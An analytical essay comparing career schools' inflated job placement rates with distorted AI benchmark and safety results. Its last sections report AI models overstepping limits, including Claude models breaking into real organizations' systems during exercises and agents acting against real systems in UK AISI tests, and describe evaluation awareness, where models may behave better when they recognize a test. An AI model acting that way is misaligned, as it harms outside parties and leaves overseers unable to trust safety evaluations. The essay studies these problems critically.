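The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2024) found that between 2017 and 2019 the school advertised that 86% of its students were hired within six months, and that from 2019 it advertised rates of at least 71%. Its private reports to investors consistently showed rates closer to 50%. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also announced on Twitter that 100% of one cohort had found jobs, and later acknowledged in a private message that the cohort was a single student. BloomTech and Allred settled the case without admitting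 or denying the findings.

In *Lambda School's Misleading Promises* (Intelligencer, New York Magazine, 2020), Vincent Woo traced the 86% figure to a report on the school's first 71 graduates, which the school had submitted to a voluntary reporting council for bootcamps. The council's chief executive told Woo that the report had not gone through the standard independent audit, and that the school had not answered her messages about auditing and further reports. By then the school had about 2,500 students.

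A rate of 86% among 71 graduates means 61 of them found jobs. Even if that count was right, 71 is a small sample. If those graduates were a random sample of everyone the school would go on to teach, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 76% to 92%. For the cohort of one, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, so we can learn almost nothing about the school from that result.

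Chance cannot explain the difference between 86% and the 50% in the investor reports, because 50% is far below the interval. Either later graduates did worse than the first 71 or the school counted the first 71 too generously. Later graduates may well have done worse, because the school was growing fast and its early classes were not a random sample of all its students. But Sabrina Baez, the school's former director of career readiness, estimated in an interview with Woo that only 50% to 60% of the first 71 had found work within six months, which would be about 36 to 43 people instead of 61.

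Allred gave several explanations for the 50% figure, which appeared in a May 2019 memo to the start-up investor Y Combinator. He first told Woo that it covered only graduates earning more than $50,000, but the school's website claimed that the 86% also earned that much. He then said that some cohorts had placement rates as low as 50%, and that the memo's risk section would naturally use the lowest number. Daniel Milano's *Demand for Arbitration* (2022), a former student's legal claim against the school, reports that Allred wrote on Twitter in 2021 that the figure was the share of *enrolled* students who got jobs that required repayment.

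The last explanation could in principle reconcile the two numbers. If 58% of the students who enrol finish the course, and 86% of those find jobs, then 50% of enrolled students find jobs. But the memo referred to "cohorts that are 6 months graduated", which does not seem to include dropouts. The same section stated that the school was "unable to place students at scale", which would be strange if 86% of graduates were finding work.

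Milano's claim is one side of a dispute, but it quotes an internal document from 2018. On 2 August that year, the school announced on its blog that every graduate who had been on the job market for six months was either working full-time as a software engineer or had joined a start-up for equity. The next day, managers reprimanded the director of career readiness because only 16 of the 48 graduates assigned to her had found jobs. Both statements could be true, since most of the 48 had probably graduated less than six months earlier. But readers of the blog post would not have known that the school's managers considered its placement rate too low.

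### Why "we don't get paid until you do" was no guarantee

The school promised on its website, "We don't get paid until you do." A student who could not check the school's placement rate might reasonably have concluded that the school would lose money if the rate were false.

That reasoning works for contracts that the school keeps. A graduate earning $75,000 would pay it 17% of two years' income, or $25,500, while one who never found a qualifying job would pay nothing. The school could expect an average of $12,750 per student if half the students found such jobs, but only $7,650 if 30% did.

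But the school sold many of the contracts to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. It then had its money whether or not the student found a job. Selling a contract for $10,000 earned the school more than it could expect from keeping it, unless at least 39% of students found $75,000 jobs. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, early sales brought in far more revenue than graduates' payments on the contracts the school still held.

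After selling the contracts, the school still had some incentive to place students, because investors who lost money on one batch would presumably pay less for the next. But at best, that would protect future students. Investors also had the school's private figures to help them set a price, while students had only the advertised ones.

Allred told Woo that the school had sold contracts only in its early days and now took advances from investors, backed by the contracts. Woo dismissed this as a semantic distinction, but it seems to matter, because if the school had to repay the advances in full however its graduates did, it would still lose money on those who found no work. But Woo also wrote that investors took on some of the risk, which left the school with less of it.

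The promise would have been weaker than it sounded even if the school had kept every contract. Woo reported, based on internal documents, that the school could make a profit as long as one in four students found a tech job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the school had acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them. The school needed some students to succeed, but it could profit while most of them failed, and advertising a high placement rate helped it enrol more students.

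### Minimum rates set by accreditors

Accredited schools have a further reason to inflate their placement rates, because a low rate can lead to expulsion by their accreditor, and few could survive the loss of federal aid that follows. Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards* (2026) explains that federal rules require accreditors to set standards for student achievement but leave them considerable freedom over the benchmarks and their enforcement. ACCSC and ACCET both set a minimum placement rate of 70%. ACCET requires a school to submit a plan for any programme that falls short. If the programme is on warning, the school must also analyse its admissions standards, its teaching and the local job market.

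Schools are most tempted to inflate a rate that falls just below the minimum. Raising it from 69% to 71% spares a school the extra scrutiny, while raising it from 85% to 87% makes no difference to the accreditor. In a small programme, one graduate can determine whether the rate meets the minimum. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Graduation and Employment Rate Disclosure* (2022) lists one school's results beside ACCSC's minimum. Five students started the school's automotive technology programme, 80% graduated and the employment rate was 75%, which suggests that three of four graduates found jobs. With one fewer job, the rate would have been 50%. Whether such a programme passes can therefore depend on whether staff count one borderline job as related to the training.

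The same school reported an employment rate of 23% for building maintenance and 0% for administrative assistants, so a minimum rate does not lead every school to inflate every figure. Still, accreditors are aware of the temptation, and ACCET now prohibits schools from paying employers to hire their graduates, which Heald did through temporary agencies.

Neither DeVry nor BloomTech shows the effect of these minimums. DeVry designed its own formula for use in advertising, and BloomTech's students could not use federal aid. A public programme provides better evidence that a target can distort results without a profit motive.

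### Public job training centres

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged people at the US government's expense. The Department of Labor largely let the centres decide whom to admit and how to train them, and judged the centres by their results. The centres collected no tuition and had no investors, but those that did well received modest budget increases.

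The programme was meant to raise trainees' earnings over the long term, but nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training. Researchers estimated this with an experiment at 16 of the centres, admitting some applicants at random and barring the others from the programme for 18 months. The experiment took seven years and cost over $21 million, according to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*. For routine use, the Department of Labor chose cheaper measures. An important early one was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme. The Department compared each centre's result with a target adjusted for the local job market and the kind of people the centre served.

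Trainees moved in and out of work from week to week, so a centre's score on this measure depended on the date each trainee's enrolment ended. A centre with any control over that date could end a trainee's enrolment on the day she found a job, and keep a jobless trainee enrolled in the hope that she would find one.

The measure also rewarded centres for how many people found work, whether or not the training had helped them. Suppose that 70% of the people at one centre would have found work without any training, and 75% find it with training. At another centre the figures are 20% and 45%. The first centre has the higher employment rate, but its training raised that rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 25 at the second. Adjusting the targets reduces this problem only to the extent that the adjustment reflects how employable people were before training.

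In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the economists Courty and Marschke found that centres reported their outcomes strategically to get the largest awards, and that this damaged the programme's real goal.

Gaming is hard to detect because people hide it, so Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* tests for it indirectly. It compares how closely a performance measure tracked the organization's true goal before and after the measure began to count. If the relationship weakens, people have probably found ways to raise the score without doing better work. The relationship did weaken in the data, although other changes at the same time could in principle have the same effect.

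In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that the programme's short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-run effects. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) explain that this can happen when a centre encourages people to get more education. Their employment and earnings fall at first, which lowers the centre's score, but rise later.

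Some responses to the incentives did little harm. Critics had worried most about cream skimming, in which centres pick applicants who would do well anyway, but Heckman and colleagues found that it had little effect on the programme's efficiency. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that incentives did affect selection, with caseworkers enrolling more people from a particular group when the rules made that group more attractive to serve.

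These studies describe clever reporting and selective admission, which are far milder than Everest's 288 invented hires. Profit probably explains some of the difference, since DeVry and BloomTech had far more to gain from a good placement figure than a training centre hoping for a slightly larger budget. But those small budget increases were enough to change what the centres reported.

The Department of Labor changed its measures repeatedly, at least partly to stop the gaming. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which the Department set a measure, local managers learned how to game it, and the Department found out and revised it. Local managers had the advantage because they worked with the programme every day and knew which decisions would affect the numbers. The officials who designed the measures could see those decisions only afterwards and were slow to respond.

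## Are AI developers' capability scores distorted in the same ways?

AI developers have distorted capability scores in several of the ways that schools distorted placement rates. They have advertised scores from a version of a model that customers could not get, published the best of many results, and led with figures from unusually generous test setups. But nobody has shown that a leading developer made up a score the way staff at Everest's Texas campus made up 288 hires. Outsiders also exposed the most notorious AI case within days, while DeVry used its 90% claim for eight years.

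### A leaderboard entry that customers could not download

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement gave the model a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reported that this score put Maverick in second place. But the score came from a different version of Maverick, which Meta had customized to win votes and had not released.

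LMArena then added the version that anyone could download, and it came in 32nd. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although most of its competitors had been out for some time. The customized version owed part of its success to presentation. It dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, The Decoder found.

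Meta had partly disclosed the substitution. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which a reader could easily have taken to mean an early build of the same model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. In a statement on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its rules.

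The closest case among schools is BloomTech, which used the results of its first 71 graduates to recruit thousands of later students. Those 71 had at least taken BloomTech's course, whereas Meta's customers could not get the model that ranked second.

Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

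LeCun's remark doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a developer can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions. But it suggests that the substitution went beyond LMArena. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticized Meta's AI work, so he may have had a grudge. On this point, though, he is probably right, because Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores in particular areas.

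### Testing many versions and publishing one

Before a release, developers could test several versions of a model on LMArena under false names, then publish the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the versions tested this way from January to March 2025. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic labs had none.

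Publishing only the best score overstates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions score higher by chance, and the developer publishes the highest score. A school with 27 small classes could do the same by advertising only the class with the highest placement rate.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, far enough apart for four other developers' models to fall between them on the leaderboard. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

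LMArena disputed how much this matters in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, as they should. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new users voted.

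A rough calculation shows why the estimates differ. Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11. The largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so if a developer tested 27 identical copies with that much noise, the best score would on average be about 22 points too high. More votes reduce the noise and therefore the gain, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible for identical models.

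If the versions really differ in quality, the developer can gain much more, but part of that gain is real. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is fair if the developer releases that model, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

The two sides also disagreed about whether all developers had the same chance to test several versions. LMArena said any developer could test as many as LMArena's system could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues called the practice undisclosed and said they had learned of it only after asking about something else. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. LMArena did promise to mark some scores as "provisional". If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the label would stay until 2,000 people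 had voted after the release.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about a tenth of the more than 52,000 possible scores. Most of the gaps have innocent explanations, since developers drop old benchmarks as models master them and nobody goes back to run new ones on old models. Some developers may also leave out bad results, but the data cannot show how often, because nobody knows what the missing scores would have been.

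Many career schools have less freedom than AI developers to choose which results they report. Accreditors such as ACCSC and ACCET judge each programme by its placement rate, so the schools they accredit have to report bad rates to them as well as good ones. No one requires an AI developer to run a particular capability benchmark.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model on the market could solve more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Within days, Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested o3 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

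OpenAI and Epoch AI had measured different things:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive", in OpenAI's words | Probably smaller |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* listed the scaffold, the computing budget and the choice of problems as possible reasons for the gap. The model had changed as well. BusinessGhana reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the prerelease version on a different benchmark, called the released o3 "a different model" and said that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimized the released version for cost and speed.

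The change of problems cannot account for the whole gap. Solving 25% of 180 problems means solving 45. If Epoch AI's 290 problems included all of those 180, and o3 failed all the others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. The rest of the drop, from 16% to 10%, must then have come from the model, the scaffold, the amount of computing or luck.

Both scores could therefore be accurate. In December, OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result. But it put the higher one in the headline, much as Flatiron advertised its 98.5% employment rate while a longer report separated full-time from part-time work. A customer who bought access to o3 in April because of the 25% score would not have got the model or the amount of computing that produced it.

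OpenAI had also commissioned this benchmark's 300 core problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, and had exclusive access to some of them. Epoch AI drew criticism for disclosing the funding only after OpenAI had announced o3. Access to the problems gave OpenAI a chance its rivals lacked to tune its model to the test, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so.

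Epoch AI later changed both the setup and the test behind its own 10% score. In November 2025 it raised the number of tokens a model could use per problem tenfold, because newer models kept running out. In June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An outsider's score isn't influenced by the developer's interest in a high number, but it still depends on the outsider's setup and the quality of the test.

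The same problem affects the comparison charts in many launch announcements. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that only 8 of the developers had rerun the competing models under a single setup. In 22 of the reports, some or all of the competitors' scores came from other documents. Sometimes a developer has to copy scores because it cannot run a rival's model. But if it tests its own model with a good scaffold and copies a rival's score from a worse one, the chart will favour its own model even if every number is correct.

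### Extra attempts and dropped tasks

A developer can also raise a score by giving the model more attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition with one answer per question and 86.7% when the evaluators took the most common of many answers, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. This method is legitimate, since users can do the same without knowing the right answer. Scores such as pass@5 are more generous, because they count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. They are relevant only to users who can tell which attempt that is.

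Dropping tasks works like Heald's practice of calling jobless graduates unavailable. This invented example combines both methods. A benchmark has 100 programming tasks. The model always solves 30 of them, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the other 50. Its attempts at a task are independent. With one attempt per task, it solves 30 + 10 = 40 tasks on average.

With five attempts per task, the model has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of solving each of the 20 uncertain tasks at least once, which brings the total to about 49. Now suppose the developer's staff review the tasks the model failed, decide that 15 of the 50 it never solves are "broken", and remove them.

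| What the developer reports | Tasks solved | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| One attempt, 15 failed tasks dropped | 40 | 85 | 47% |
| Best of five attempts | 49.4 | 100 | 49% |
| Best of five attempts, 15 failed tasks dropped | 49.4 | 85 | 58% |
| One attempt, broken tasks dropped whether solved or not | 35 | 80 | 44% |

The 15 tasks may really be broken, but the staff looked only at failures. Some of the tasks the model solved are probably broken too, for example because the grader accepts incomplete answers. If a full review found 5 such tasks among the 30 the model always solves, removing them would lower the score from 47% to 44% (last row).

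How much extra attempts raise a score depends heavily on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. A model that scores 40% on one attempt would score about 92% on best-of-five if it had a 40% chance on every task, but still 40% if it always solved the same tasks and never solved the others. A reader therefore cannot work out the single-attempt score from a best-of-five score.

Real exclusions have often been smaller than the one in the example. The Decoder reported that OpenAI tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, because of "infrastructure challenges". If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 67% and 71%, depending on how it did on the other 23. The exclusion therefore adds at most about three points, whereas Heald's exclusions turned 57% into 100%.

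Epoch AI also drops tasks, using only the 484 that work on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A developer that reports results on fewer than 500 tasks is therefore not necessarily hiding anything, but two testers that drop different tasks are not giving quite the same test.

### Answers the model had already seen

More than half of the graduates DeVry counted as having jobs in their field had found those jobs well before they graduated. Contamination has a similar effect on an AI score. If a model's training data contained a test question and its answer, the model may answer correctly without being able to solve similar problems. This can happen unintentionally because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code.

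In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024, largely for this reason. The benchmark's tasks are real bugs from 12 public software projects, and the human-written fixes are also online. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new line of code and its position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

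These probes prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score. It found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on at least one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software in question.

OpenAI also found a flaw that lowers scores. Its engineers checked 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. If 82 of 500 tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement, and any model that scored much higher would probably have done so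 by remembering answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That 80.3% is suspicious in itself. OpenAI's reviewers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, leaving 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so even if the best model solved every sound task, it also passed 56 broken ones. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, but the reviewers considered this the main flaw in only about 30 tasks. On the rest, the model may have guessed unstated requirements or seen the answers in training. The reviewers may also have been too strict.

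OpenAI had an interest in this dispute because it sells a coding model and chooses which benchmarks to promote. But it published evidence against its own models as well as its competitors', and it withdrew its earlier advice. DeVry, by contrast, kept advertising its placement figure after its own staff objected.

A developer can also train a model for a test without seeing the questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from LMArena and measured it on ArenaHard, a test of similar questions. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with none of these conversations in its training examples and 49.9% when they made up 70%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to a leaderboard with human voters. Still, the result suggests that a developer with plenty of data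 from a popular test can raise a model's score on that test more than its general ability.

### How often do outsiders get a different score?

Most of the cases so far became known because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how accurate developers' scores usually are. Finding that out requires comparing many scores with independent measurements, which few people have done.

In the most direct comparison, Epoch AI checked developers' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against its own repeated runs on models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores were close to Epoch AI's, and systematic overestimates were rare. In a typical match, Xiaomi reported 83.7% for its MiMo-V2-Flash on the hardest part of the test, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. In one of the exceptions, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October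 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings.

However, GPQA is an easy case because its questions are multiple-choice, which leaves little room for argument about scaffolds or graders. Scores on long programming tasks should vary more.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, found more disagreement. It gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score, so those scores couldn't be compared. Where several parties had published one, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower group of 181 comparisons between different organizations, 94 (52%) differed by that much.

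The two percentages show how much the denominator matters. They also show that two organizations testing the same model on the same benchmark often get noticeably different scores. They don't show that developers exaggerate, because the threshold counts differences in both directions and some of the comparisons may be between two outside testers.

When an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the outsider's test may be at fault. Epoch AI improved its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and many models' scores jumped although the models had not changed, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Anyone who had accused developers of inflating their scores because Epoch AI's older ones were lower would have been unfair to some of them. The Department of Education's recalculated rates for Everest had a similar weakness, because they depended on the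 paperwork.

If a model has memorized the answers to a benchmark, an outsider who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer. Epoch AI's comparison is therefore good evidence that developers report their GPQA results honestly, but much weaker evidence of how well the models would do on new scientific questions.

Meta's more recent models have held up better than Llama 4. When the company launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune noted that its published scores were competitive with those of the leading developers but that independent experts had yet to test them. Later that year Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on an updated version, Muse Spark 1.3, which tied for sixth in the ranking that Lin and Lin reproduce, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 at various settings. This result supports the general claim that Meta had caught up with the leaders,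 though it doesn't verify each of Meta's original scores.

### Rerunning a test in days

Checking a school's placement rate is slow even for a government. The Department of Education published its recalculated rates for Everest in November 2015, when some of the original figures were five years old and the school's owner had already shut down.

Anyone with access to an AI model and a public benchmark can run the test again, often for little money. LMArena responded to the complaints about Maverick within about three days of the model's release, and Epoch AI had its own score for o3 within days of that model's release. After IQuest-Coder, a small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, a single developer posting on X found that the test environment was apparently misconfigured. Competitors have good reason to look for such errors, whereas a rival college could never have obtained Heald's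 placement files.

Being caught so quickly probably discourages some exaggeration. LeCun said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4. Corinthian's managers had much less reason to expect anyone to recalculate their placement rates within a week.

But a rerun is a reliable check only if the tester knows how the original test was run. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had tested, outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average and developers reported none. If an outsider gets a lower score when settings are missing, the developer can say the outsider used the wrong setup, and nobody can prove otherwise.

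Developers' own documents also rarely include independent checks. Of the 40 technical reports in *The novelty exposed*, only 8 included any test by a third party. Reuel and colleagues found that scores reported only by developers were most common on general benchmarks and benchmarks for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Long tasks cost more to rerun, and their results depend heavily on the scaffold.

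Outsiders also cannot rerun a test on a model they cannot use. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score about four months before it released the model, and until then customers and investors had little evidence besides OpenAI's own claim. OpenAI never sold the version that scored over 25%, so Epoch AI could test only the version released in its place.

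## Are safety results harder to trust than capability scores?

Safety results are usually harder to trust than capability scores, mainly because ordinary use rarely exposes a wrong safety result. Customers soon notice a weak model, but most will never see a dangerous act that happens once in 50,000 tasks, so a developer's false claim of a near-zero failure rate can go undetected for a long time.

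Schools' inflated placement rates eventually produced disappointed graduates, some of whom complained, sued or talked to reporters. Few people see an AI model's rare dangerous behaviour, so few can report it. Outsiders reran capability tests on Llama 4 and o3, but they can't easily rerun safety tests, because developers often test for dangerous abilities with a model's safeguards switched off and don't sell that version to the public.

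### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 tasks that it could finish more easily by breaking a rule, and the model never breaks it. The measured failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be about 1%. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which 300 clean trials in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

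A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. The table shows how easily a model with a real problem can pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

An error of one percentage point in a programming score hardly matters to a buyer, but in a failure rate it can be the difference between a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves thousands of times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is expensive if each trial is a long task.

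The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, running 30 scenarios ten times each gives only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 reports results from a test OpenAI had built to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Even a small test would show that Astra was better, because a model with a 48% failure rate would get through ten trials without a failure only about once in 700 attempts. Showing that Astra's rate is close to zero takes far more trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and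 after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

### Situations nobody thought to test

The denominator of a placement rate comes from a list of graduates, and an investigator can ask for the whole list. Safety tests have no equivalent, because nobody can list every situation in which a model will be used. A developer tests the situations its staff think of, and the results may not hold in others.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

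The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, but they weren't scattered at random. When Anthropic later recreated the circumstances, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. A handful of trials in those circumstances would have caught the behaviour. If the incidents had been random, a test of 300 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including one.

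Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Its audit before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since added tests of this kind and expects that other gaps remain.

To interpret a clean safety result, a reader therefore needs to know which situations the developer tested as well as how many trials it ran. A developer could accurately report finding no problems in a million trials, even if none of them covered the situations where problems would occur.

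### When a low score is the convenient one

Schools had a reason to inflate their job placement rates, but on tests of dangerous abilities, an AI developer may have a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the developer may have to add costly safeguards or delay the release, and a low score lets it avoid both.

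A developer can reverse any method that inflates a capability score to get a low one. It can give the model fewer attempts, less computing power or a poorly designed scaffold, or count refusals as failures. For example, if a model refuses to answer 40 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 45% when refusals count as failures and 75% when they are excluded.

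| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| Exclude them | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% |
| Count them as successes | 85 ÷ 100 | 85% |

Heald made itself look better by excluding people from the denominator of its placement rate, but in a safety test the convenient choice for a developer is to leave refusals in and mark them wrong. This is a mistake because a model that refuses a question may know the answer, and a determined user may get it to respond. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound on what the model could do, but under this method a model that refuses more will appear more capable even if it has learned nothing new.

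None of this proves that any developer has weakened a test on purpose, but under-testing would be harder to detect than anything the schools did. The Department of Education could recalculate Heald's rates because the school kept files on its graduates. A developer that stops testing after two days instead of two weeks creates no false record, and an investigator would have to guess what the longer test might have shown.

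Developers sometimes report results that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, this means the model can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that always tested weakly would be very unlikely to have reached that conclusion.

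Thorough testing can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave AI agents internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work about two months later. Some tests are presumably weak because the tester wanted to avoid an accident.

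### Models that recognize a test

A graduate's job stays the same when an auditor phones the employer to ask about it. Schools could prepare for such calls, as Paramount Services did by bringing in pharmacy technicians for an unpaid tryout, but an auditor could still find the facts. But a model's behaviour may depend on whether it recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness.

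Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. *‘I think you're testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reported more signs of evaluation awareness than before. OpenAI also reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may behave better, may be better at spotting a simulated workplace, or both, and we can't tell which from the test result alone.

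Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials will be about 55%, compared with 0.2% if the model never recognized a test.

The usual remedies do little to show whether a model behaves differently outside a safety test. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in the test. An outsider who reruns the same test will probably get the same low rate of unsafe behavior, and an auditor who checks the developer's records will find them accurate. Checking records against the facts settles most disputes about a placement rate, but for a safety result the tester also has to show that the model would have behaved the same way outside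 the test.

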